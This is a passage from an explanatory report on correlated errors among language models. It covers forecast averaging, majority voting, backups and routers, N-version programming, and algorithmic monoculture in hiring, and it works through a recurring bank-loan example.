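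*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports almost all the figures needed for this calculation. On 568 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had Brier scores of 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 0.118, 0.071 and 0.140, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. If we treat the variation across questions as the random part, Ueda and Nakano's formula gives the average of the three forecasts a squared bias of 0.012, a variance term of 0.054 and a covariance term of 0.083. Its Brier score would be the sum of these terms, about 0.15, which is better than the best single model's score.

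Adding more similar models, however many, would lower the score only to about 0.14. Subtracting the shared bias of 0.11 from the three-model average would lower it to about the same level, if the bias were equally large on new questions.

The correlation of 0.77 is the right number for this calculation, but it overstates how alike the models are, because their errors on each question all depend on the same uncertain outcome. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they had reasoned differently.

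Averaging nearly identical forecasts improves accuracy little. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, or about 1%. By Krogh and Vedelsby's formula, this gain equals the spread of the forecasts, so anyone could have calculated it before the matches were played.

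A model's own score is also a poor guide to what it adds to an average. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best combination of five forecasts from five models on 113 questions. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but excluding it lowered the best combination's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. With so few questions and no margins of error, the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

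Averaging can greatly improve accuracy when forecasts differ enough. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging independent forecasts for the same question dramatically outperformed a single forecast. Those forecasts must have varied far more than the repeated estimates in Fortuna and Bertalanič's test, probably because the system searches for evidence before it answers. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), the median forecast of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people, but the test had only 31 questions, too few to establish that the two were equally accurate.

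In the largest comparison, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 1,121 pairs of models. The plain average scored at least as well as both members in 65.7% of pairs, and a weighted combination, with weights learned from other questions, did so in 95.7%. These weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also correct a shared lean towards "yes", which a plain average keeps. Using up to five models instead of two brought little further improvement. The result for learned weights may be somewhat inflated, because related parts of the same question could fall into both the training and the test data.

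Learned weights can also improve an average that does worse than always answering 50%. On 94 questions that were settled after the models' training data ended, Douven's plain average of 15 models had a Brier score of 0.313, well above the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A weighted combination scored 0.241, which is much better than the plain average but only slightly better than always answering 50%. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

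## Majority votes: measuring how often models make the same mistake

The usual argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, lists its assumptions. The voters choose between two options by simple majority, each is more likely to be right than wrong, all are equally accurate, and they vote independently. Any group of three, five or another odd number of such voters is then right more often than one voter alone, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If each voter is right with probability p, the majority of n voters is right with probability

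sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. If each voter is wrong on 20% of cases, a majority of three is wrong on 10.4%, a majority of nine on 2% and a majority of 25 on about 0.04%. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, extra voters make things worse.

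Both of Condorcet's conclusions are controversial. *Jury Theorems*, an encyclopedia entry, describes later theorems in which even very large groups remain fallible. The weak assumption is that votes are independent. Dietrich attributes failures of independence to common causes, and suggests assuming independence only after holding fixed everything the voters face in common. For example, suppose a loan form has no space for a second income, and each model independently has a 70% chance of wrongly refusing an applicant who has one. Adding models would then make the majority more likely to wrongly refuse that applicant, even if each model is right on 80% of files overall.

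In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, Ladha (1992) replaced the assumption that voters are independent with a weaker condition. According to Kaniovski, Ladha showed that Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a limit, but this limit gets lower as the group grows, so a correlation that is low enough for five voters may be too high for fifty.

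### The effective number of votes

A simple formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Count a right vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, so that the share of right votes is an average. By the same reasoning as for averaged scores, its variance is

p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) / n.

Independent votes would give p × (1 − p) / n. The correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent votes would, namely

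effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3. The formula gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) = 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6 effective votes. Adding more attempts at that correlation never raises the effective number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The error correlation averaged 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority vote would have been right on about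 94% if the models' errors had been independent. Some items are ambiguous, and on those a shared "error" may be a defensible reading that most of the 100 people didn't choose.

### Why the effective number does not give the accuracy

The effective number describes how much the vote count varies, but two systems with the same effective number can have very different accuracy. Take three models that are each wrong on 20 of 100 cases, with a correlation of 0.375 between every pair. The earlier example with errors in pairs fits this description, but so does another arrangement:

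| No model wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Effective number of votes | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 1.7 | 10% |

The majority vote in the second row does slightly better than a majority vote of three models with independent errors. Each pair of models has the same number of shared errors in both rows, but in the second row every pair's shared errors fall on the same ten cases. For three models, the majority's error rate is the sum of the rates at which each pair is wrong together, minus twice the rate at which all three are wrong. A tester can't calculate it from the accuracies and correlations alone, because they don't determine how often all three models are wrong together.

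With more models, accuracies and pairwise correlations leave more undetermined. Kaniovski points out that n voters can produce 2ⁿ patterns of right and wrong votes. Nine models can produce 512 patterns, but their accuracies, their pairwise correlations and the requirement that the patterns' probabilities add up to one give only 46 equations. Kaniovski also found a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy.

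To get from correlations to accuracy, we need a further assumption about how errors fall together. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that each vote depends on a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and that the models' hidden scores are correlated. In the simplest version, where all models are equally accurate and equally correlated, the error of an extremely large majority approaches

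Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √(correlation of the hidden scores)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. They tested 28 models on four tasks that called for approving or rejecting something, such as a piece of code. For open-weight models from different families, the hidden scores had an average correlation of about 0.6. If each model is wrong on 20% of cases, that corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, and even an unlimited number of models would leave the majority wrong on about 14%. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived the same limit for the best possible way of combining such votes, so under these assumptions a cleverer rule wouldn't get below it.

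### Repeated votes from one model

Asking one model the same question many times is an easy way to collect votes. For a fixed question, the attempts are independent, so Condorcet's reasoning applies to each question separately. Suppose an applicant would repay, but the model approves the loan on only 40% of attempts. A single attempt gives the applicant a 40% chance of approval. Taking the majority of 25 attempts lowers that chance to 15%, and taking the majority of 101 lowers it to about 2%, so voting makes the wrong decision almost certain.

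When there are more than two possible answers, repeated votes converge on the model's most common answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič proved this and showed that the correlation between attempts is

variance of the model's accuracy across questions / (average accuracy × (1 − average accuracy)).

The correlation reaches 1 when the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. For two-option questions, they also derived a limit on the gain in accuracy from voting: 2 × average accuracy × (1 − average accuracy) × (1 − correlation). A model with an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.8 could gain at most 6.4 percentage points.

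They tested 13 open-weight models on five sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Increasing the number of attempts from two to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the set. A prediction based on how often each model gave each answer was off by 0.5 points on average. Li and Hai found similar results with their 28 models. When one model voted three times, the hidden scores typically had a correlation of 1.00, and voting brought almost no improvement.

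Making the attempts more varied doesn't necessarily help. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised one model's sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, the correlation fell but the vote was no more accurate, because the extra variety consisted of more wrong answers. Nitarach gave the attempts different problem-solving strategies on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Eight attempts with the standard prompt solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, while an equal mix of four strategies solved 38 in its one run. Mixing showed no sign of a benefit, but the standard runs ranged from 34 to 42, so this result doesn't show that it does harm.

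Nitarach explains the result by a correlation that was already negative, but that figure comes from a mistake in the calculation. The calculation estimates both the accuracy and the correlation from the N attempts at a single problem, so it always gives −1/(N − 1) when some attempts are right and some are wrong. With three attempts, the result is always −0.5. Error correlation describes what happens across problems, so estimating it takes many problems.

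### How often different models give the same wrong answer

A vote among different models can correct one model's usual mistake if the others usually answer differently. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistake. On the leaderboard of 71 models mentioned earlier, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%. Most of those questions had ten options, so chance agreement was 12.7%. Every pair of models there agreed more often than chance.

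These chance rates are correct only if all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If a question has one very plausible wrong option, even two unrelated models will often choose it, so part of the agreement may come from the questions rather than from similar training. Either cause has the same effect on a vote, because the wrong votes go to the same option.

Choosing models from different companies gives limited protection against shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies have an estimated agreement rate of 60%. The rate rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, whereas sharing a company adds only about two points. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company adds about seven points and sharing an architecture about eight, compared with five for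 higher accuracy.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. The study tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

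Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail on the same questions, but the vote also failed to beat the best model because weaker models had an equal say. The models' scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, and each model had one vote. Their average was about 0.75, so the vote was much better than a typical model. Shared errors still lowered its accuracy a great deal, since 15 models with the same average but independent errors would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

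On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions, so the result doesn't justify Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group "knows" the answer. The test itself also gave the models shared reasons to fail. Some of the hardest questions asked about a document that the models hadn't received, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

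### Three trading signals that almost always agreed

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case from a live trading system. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately recommended buying or selling large US stocks, and Zhang counted a recommendation as right if the price moved in the predicted direction over about a month. In 177 cases, all three assessed the same stock on the same day and the outcome was known. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models together were worth only 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 60.1% for a single model and the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

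Over 95% of the joint recommendations were unanimous advice to buy. If three models always recommend buying, they are all right when the stock rises and all wrong when it falls, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even if they reason differently. The majority vote is then the same as any single model's recommendation.

Zhang also gives a formula for the accuracy of three correlated voters, where r is the correlation:

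majority accuracy = p × (p + r × (1 − p)) × (3 − 2p + r × (2p − 1)) / (1 + r).

The formula assumes that the voters share an accuracy that varies from case to case according to a beta distribution, a bell-like or U-shaped curve. With Zhang's figures it gives 60.1%, close to the observed result. For the three models in the table above, it gives a majority error of about 17%, but the two arrangements there have errors of 10% and 30%. The formula therefore gives a reasonable first estimate when nobody has recorded the joint errors, but the true figure may be far from it.

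The same study shows how scoring individual recommendations can misrepresent the system that uses them. One of Zhang's trading policies bought when a combination of the three models advised buying and sold when DeepSeek advised selling. Zhang measured the policy's exposure to the market by beta, the percentage change in return that goes with a 1% move in the market. The policy looked cautious when scored one recommendation at a time, with a beta of 0.69, but its actual portfolio had a beta of 1.63.

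The difference arises because the two calculations treat sales differently. When recommendations were scored individually, advice to sell earned the opposite of the stock's return, as if the policy had bet on a fall. The 53 sales therefore had a beta of −1.56, which cancelled most of the +1.66 from the 72 purchases. In the portfolio, a sale only reduced an existing holding, and the money still invested remained in stocks that swing more than the market. Scoring recommendations individually also gives each one equal weight, regardless of how much money it involves or how long the policy holds the stock. A tester therefore has to calculate the portfolio's own returns to judge its risk.

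### When voting helps

Voting works well when wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model answers correctly on 40% of attempts and the other 60% are spread over a dozen wrong answers at 5% each. With enough attempts, the correct answer will almost certainly get the most votes. If the same 60% fell on a single wrong answer, as it must on a yes-or-no question, that answer would win. Voting can therefore help more on open-ended problems than on loan decisions. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's test, the two models that reasoned before answering had less correlated attempts than the others, and voting over 30 attempts improved their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points.

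Majority votes also work better when the members are about equally accurate. If one model is right on 95% of cases and two are right on 70%, their majority is right on only 89%, even with independent errors, because the two weaker models can outvote the stronger one. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three more evenly matched methods of classifying speakers at city council meetings. The methods were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were ones that neither of the others made. The majority beat the best single method, but it would have reached about 94% with fully independent errors, so most of the possible gain was lost.

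The models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's mixed groups differed more in strength. A vote among five of these models was right on 83.2% of questions, 22 percentage points above the members' average but below the best member's 86.8%. Whether a vote helps depends on what it is compared with. Beating the average is useful if the bank doesn't know which model is best for its applicants, but if it does know, it should compare the vote with that model.

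Turkmen and colleagues proved that choosing the most accurate models builds the best group if the models' errors are independent, but not always if the errors are correlated. In one of their medical examples, four models from different families with an average accuracy of 72% reached the right answer, while a group of GPT models averaging 81% got it wrong. That is only one question, but in their tests on three datasets, choosing models for the new information each one added consistently did better than choosing by accuracy.

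Another option is to give less weight to models that resemble one another. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, including one family of five. The correlation in accuracy was 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. Bugaud first reduced each family's answers to one, then took a vote among the families that gave more weight to the more accurate ones.

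On one set of questions, the best model was right and a vote weighted only by accuracy was wrong in 2.5% of cases. Family voting got 26% of these right but lost 1.5 points on a group of easy questions that made up almost half the set, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. A version that gave accurate families even more weight gained 0.49 points on this set but lost 0.60 on another, which required reading text in images. On that second set, some families were weak and the largest one was particularly good.

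Bugaud's milder version reduces a model's weight as its family gets larger, but increases it if the family has a strong member. It improved results on all three sets, by 0.17 to 0.31 points. A classifier that was trained on questions with known answers and also considered how many families supported each answer gained 0.61 to 2.45 points. Kohli had less success with two other weighting methods, which recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Weighting by family is worth trying when one family dominates a vote, but these results suggest the gains will be modest.

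### Calculating the vote from a joint record

The bank can measure without a formula how often its majority vote is wrong, by running all three models on the same past applications. For each application, it saves one row with the correct decision, each model's answer and the applicant's group. It then applies the majority rule to every row and counts the errors.

The bank should separately count wrong refusals (of applicants who would have repaid) and wrong approvals (of applicants who would have defaulted), since models may share one kind of error more than the other. It also needs to count wrong refusals separately for women and men, as explained earlier. If the real system queries each model several times, or treats a missing answer as a refusal, the bank has to do the same in its calculation.

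The bank can use the same rows to compare the majority vote with each single model, with other weights, or with a rule that requires all three models to approve, without running the models again. It should then check the chosen rule on applications it didn't use to make the choice.

Li and Hai tested how well such a record carries over to new cases. They measured each model's errors and the correlations between them on half of their cases, then predicted the losses of many committees on the other half. They varied how heavily wrong approvals counted relative to wrong refusals. Predictions that assumed independence explained 84% of the variation in losses, and those that used the measured correlations explained 96.7%. Choosing how many approvals to require, instead of always using a majority, cut the average loss by 13% when they assumed independence and by 16% when they included the correlations.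 Both halves came from the same four benchmarks, so a bank whose applicants or models change would need a new record.

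## Failures that need every component to fail: backups, routers and job applications

A system with backups keeps working as long as at least one component works. If the bank's first model crashes, a second can take over, and then a third, so the service stops only when all three are down. The all-wrong rate, the share of cases on which every component fails, measures how often this happens. For three components that each fail on 20% of cases, the rate is 0.8% if their failures are independent. Otherwise, it can be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

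Wrong answers are harder to handle than crashes, because the system has to detect them before it can switch to a backup. Some safety systems run two separately written programs and compare the results. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two examples. If the results differ, the slat and flap control on the Airbus A310 disconnects, and railway signals around Gothenburg turn red. The comparison misses an error only if both programs produce matching wrong results.

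### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming means writing several programs to the same specification and having them vote. Its supporters assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

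Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the other 21 failed on fewer than 1% of cases. Yet on some cases, eight programs failed together. If their failures had been independent, and each of the 21 had failed on a full 1% of cases, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million cases would still have been only about 1 in 50,000.

The experiment is better evidence against independence than of how often a real system would have failed. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, although only the launch decision would matter in use. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

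### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never have any contact. For each input, take the proportion of all programmers whose program would get it wrong, and call this the input's difficulty. If we pick two programmers at random, the probability that both programs fail on that input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives

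probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

An input's difficulty is the probability that a program fails on it. If two programs failed independently, both would fail at a rate equal to the square of the average difficulty. This happens only if every input is equally difficult, and any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common. For n programs, the rate at which all of them fail is the average of difficultyⁿ.

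Suppose each of the bank's models has a 5% chance of misjudging an application among the easier three quarters and a 65% chance among the harder quarter. Each model is then wrong on 20% of applications overall. All three are wrong on 6.9%, more than eight times the 0.8% expected if their errors were independent, and nearly all of these failures are among the harder applications. Knight and Leveson's programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had caused them the most trouble, which is some direct evidence of shared difficulty.

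*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods and shows that this diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. For two teams with different methods, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between an input's difficulty under one method and its difficulty under the other. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than if the programs failed independently. But the methods have to differ in which inputs are hard under them. In a follow-up study of the 27 programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures.

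N-version programming was long rare outside safety-critical systems because writing the same program several times was expensive. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made code cheap enough for people to start experimenting with the technique again.

### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe how programs fail together. The voting examples showed that the correlations between each pair of models don't determine how often all three are wrong, even when every pair is independent.

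If components A and B are each wrong on half of all cases, independently of each other, then each of the four combinations (both right, only A wrong, only B wrong, both wrong) covers a quarter of the cases. The table shows three ways a third component, C, could also be wrong on half of the cases.

| When C is wrong | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of A and B is wrong | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
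| On half the cases, regardless of A and B | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| When A and B are both wrong or both right | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the top row, A and C are both wrong only when A is wrong and B is right, which is a quarter of the cases. In the bottom row, they are both wrong only when A and B are both wrong, which is also a quarter. The same goes for B and C. Two independent components that are each wrong half the time are both wrong in a quarter of cases, so every pair in all three rows is independent and has zero correlation. Yet all three components are wrong together in none of the cases in the top row, 1/8 in the middle row and 1/4 in the bottom row.

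The same thing can happen with the bank's three models, each wrong on 20% of applications. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of applications, and each pair is wrong without the third on 3.2%. But if the third model is wrong whenever the other two are, all three could be wrong on 4% of applications, each model wrong alone on 16%, and none wrong on 48%. Each model would still be wrong on 20% of applications and each pair would still be wrong together on 4%, so no test of two models at a time could detect that all three now fail together five times as often.

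### The ceiling for routers and votes

Some systems use a router, which picks one of several models to answer each question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a router can only choose a wrong answer when every model is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The same limit applies to majority votes and to any other rule that outputs one of the models' own answers. It doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer after reading the others, or to averages, since two estimates that are off by +4 and −4 average to the right value.

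The ceiling also gives the largest possible gain over the best single model:

largest gain = error rate of the best model − all-wrong rate.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems that call for a written answer. The best model got 16.4% of the problems wrong, and all 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A perfect router could therefore have improved on the best model by 11.2 percentage points.

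Actual routers may gain far less than a perfect one. Chen tested four on another set of questions, where a perfect router choosing among 15 models would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points. One router beat the best model by half a point, which could easily be chance. Two did worse than the best model, and the fourth, GPT-5-mini with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best model. A perfect router has to predict which model will be right when they disagree, and the questions apparently contained little information about that. The bank can treat the all-wrong rate as a lower limit on its error rate, but it is unlikely to get that low.

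### Seventeen problems that every model got wrong

Chen also tested how well pairwise correlations predict the all-wrong rate, using the hidden scores described earlier, which follow a bell curve and are correlated between models. Even with a separate correlation fitted to every pair, this approach predicted that all 67 models would be wrong on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed 5.2%. A simpler version with one average correlation was exact for two models, by construction, but it increasingly underestimated the rate as Chen added more. With all 67, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted one.

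The formula needs the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which averaged 0.78, rather than the ordinary error correlation, which was 0.53. Using 0.53 gives a predicted rate of 0.16%, which makes the observed rate look 32 times too high. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

With only seventeen problems, the true all-wrong rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Faulty answer keys could also create apparent joint failures, because if the key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly counts as wrong. Chen doesn't report checking the keys for the mathematics problems. A prediction of 2.3% corresponds to between seven and eight problems, so nine or ten bad keys among the 330 would explain the whole excess. Errors in automatic marking can have the same effect, and Chen had to re-mark all the answers after finding that the first marking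 program had got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 points.

Bad answer keys are a less likely explanation for Chen's results on programming problems, because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the tests. All 18 models still failed on 5 of 63. This supports the view that strong models sometimes all fail together, but five cases are too few to estimate how often.

How often all the models fail together depends heavily on the answer format. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. At least one model got each question right when the questions were multiple-choice, but all of them failed the same 10 questions when they had to write their own answers. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 18 models didn't know an answer and each guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong only 0.6% of the time.

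The two versions aren't perfectly comparable, because 52 models took the multiple-choice version and only 18 took the written one, and all the models in a smaller group are more likely to fail together. The number of failures also depends on the marking. Five language models judged the written answers by majority vote. If Chen had accepted an answer whenever at least one judge did, there would have been 3 joint failures, and if all five had to accept it, there would have been 19. Even the lower count is more than the multiple-choice version's zero, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a set of backups look much safer than it will be when the models write their own answers.

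### Difficult questions or a common cause

Many models may fail on the same question because they learned the same mistake from the same data, or because the question is hard. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that difficulty explains most joint failures. Using past results for 395 models on 27,842 questions, Zinner measured how much more often two models failed together than their individual error rates would suggest. The median was 0.498, on a scale where 0 means no more often than by chance. Zinner then fitted an item-response model, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 questions, a small correlation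 of 0.068 remained.

However, the adjustment can hide common causes. An item-response model estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If 300 models have learned the same false fact, the question is classified as difficult, and the shared mistake disappears from the remaining errors. If the difficulty estimates come from the same answers, the remaining errors on each question sum to roughly zero across the models, so their average correlation must be close to zero or slightly negative. Zinner's first result therefore shows that joint failures are concentrated on particular questions, but it gives little evidence about why so many models get those questions wrong.

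Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that shared question difficulty doesn't fully explain why models make the same errors. If it did, two equally accurate pairs of models should share about equally many errors. They compared how 38 models wrote answers to 100 open-ended prompts, using a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in the order of the text. Pairs that wrote less alike also chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after adjusting for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The relation was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. In groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure, all five were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100 than in equally capable groups, so choosing backups this way helps only a little.

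Chen interprets the excess of joint failures as evidence of a common cause that pairwise correlations can't capture. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, though, a few questions with a difficulty close to 100%, which nearly every model misses, would produce the same pattern, so test results alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A tester can learn more by changing the suspected cause. Zinner gave every model the same severely conflicting instructions, which multiplied joint failures by 4.3. Giving every model the same wrong evidence had a modest effect in an older group of models and no clear effect in a newer one. The bank could take the applications that all three of its models misjudged, add the second income that its form leaves out, and run the models again. If the errors disappear, the form was the common cause and the bank can fix it. But a better form or a fourth model would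 not have helped if the applicants defaulted because of illnesses nobody could have foreseen.

The bank can predict the all-wrong rate without knowing the cause by counting the joint failures in the same record of past applications that it uses to calculate its majority vote. This works only if failures are common enough to count. For life-critical software, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical amount of testing can establish that separately written programs fail independently.

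### Applicants whom every employer rejects

People who apply for several jobs need only one offer, so each application is a backup for the others. Systemic exclusion happens when all or nearly all of the employers reject the same person. It becomes more likely when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, which Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop of similar plants (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, *Monocultural Biases*, 2026).

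Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with 60 real CVs and 20 language models. Each employer used a model to rank the applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, roughly as many as if they had applied to only five or six independent employers. If all 20 had used one model with the same ranking, 75% would have got no interview. Slightly more applicants got no interview when employers used models from a single company, or only each company's latest model, than when they chose models at random.

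Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates for the job, so the figure is not an all-wrong rate. If every employer ranked applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. To find out how many people are wrongly excluded, a tester needs an independent judgement of who deserved an interview.

### What drives the level and what drives the gaps

Bone and colleagues tried to separate agreement about merit from shared demographic bias. They tested ten open-weight models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text-continuing model into an assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two candidates for a vacancy. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest that the candidate was Black or white, male or female, and older or younger, and left the rest of both profiles unchanged. They counted this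 candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the candidate less than half the time.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded overall | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If each of the ten models independently rejected half the candidates, at least nine would reject the same person only 1.1% of the time. The models agreed on rejections more often than that even before post-training, and much more often afterwards.

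Bone and colleagues averaged each candidate's results over all eight demographic versions to see where the agreement came from. Names and dates can't explain a correlation between models' averages. Post-training raised that correlation by 0.377, but raised the correlation between the models' demographic biases by only 0.092. After post-training, how well a candidate's skills, job title and degree matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in choices, up from 9.3%. Demographic traits explained about 1.5% both before and after. The rise in overall exclusion therefore seems to come mostly from shared judgements of merit.

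These judgements could still be wrong. The profiles were artificial, so nobody knew which candidate would have done the job better, and the measure of merit was how closely the profile's wording matched the vacancy's. Most of the variation in choices remained unexplained. If all ten models overvalued the same university, for example, that would also count as agreement unrelated to demographics.

The gaps between groups are easier to explain, because the groups' profiles differed only in names and dates. Any systematic gap must therefore come from how the models responded to those details. Age mattered most. After post-training, an average of 20.1% of the older versions were excluded, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones. All ten models favoured younger candidates, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points.

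Agreement about merit also widens these gaps. Suppose ten models rejected 47% of younger and 53% of older candidates, close to the average age bias that Bone and colleagues measured. If the models decided independently, at least nine would reject 0.6% of the younger candidates and 1.7% of the older ones, a gap of 1.1 percentage points. The observed gap was 5.6 points. When models largely agree on who is weaker, many more candidates are close to being rejected by nine models, so a small shared bias is enough to exclude them.

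The exclusion rates depend heavily on the task. In a second version, where the models rated one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, every group's exclusion rate was below 1% before post-training and between 47% and 55% afterwards. Older candidates again did worse, so the direction of the bias seems more reliable than any particular rate.

### How similar algorithms can help applicants

The simulations so far count interviews or favourable choices, but a job can go to only one person. Peng and Garg argue that this changes the conclusion. In their theory, as Kim and colleagues summarise it, similar algorithms don't reduce the number of people hired, because employers still have the same jobs to fill. The applicants whom the algorithms favour can choose among several offers, so on average the people hired get jobs they like better.

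Suppose two employers each have one job, and both rank Ana first and Ben second. Ana gets two offers and takes the job she prefers, and Ben gets the other. If each applicant is equally likely to prefer either job, Ana always gets her favourite and Ben gets his half the time, so an applicant's average chance of getting their favourite is 75%. If instead one employer ranks Ana first and the other ranks Ben first, both jobs are still filled, but each applicant gets only one offer, and the chance that it is for their favourite job is 50%.

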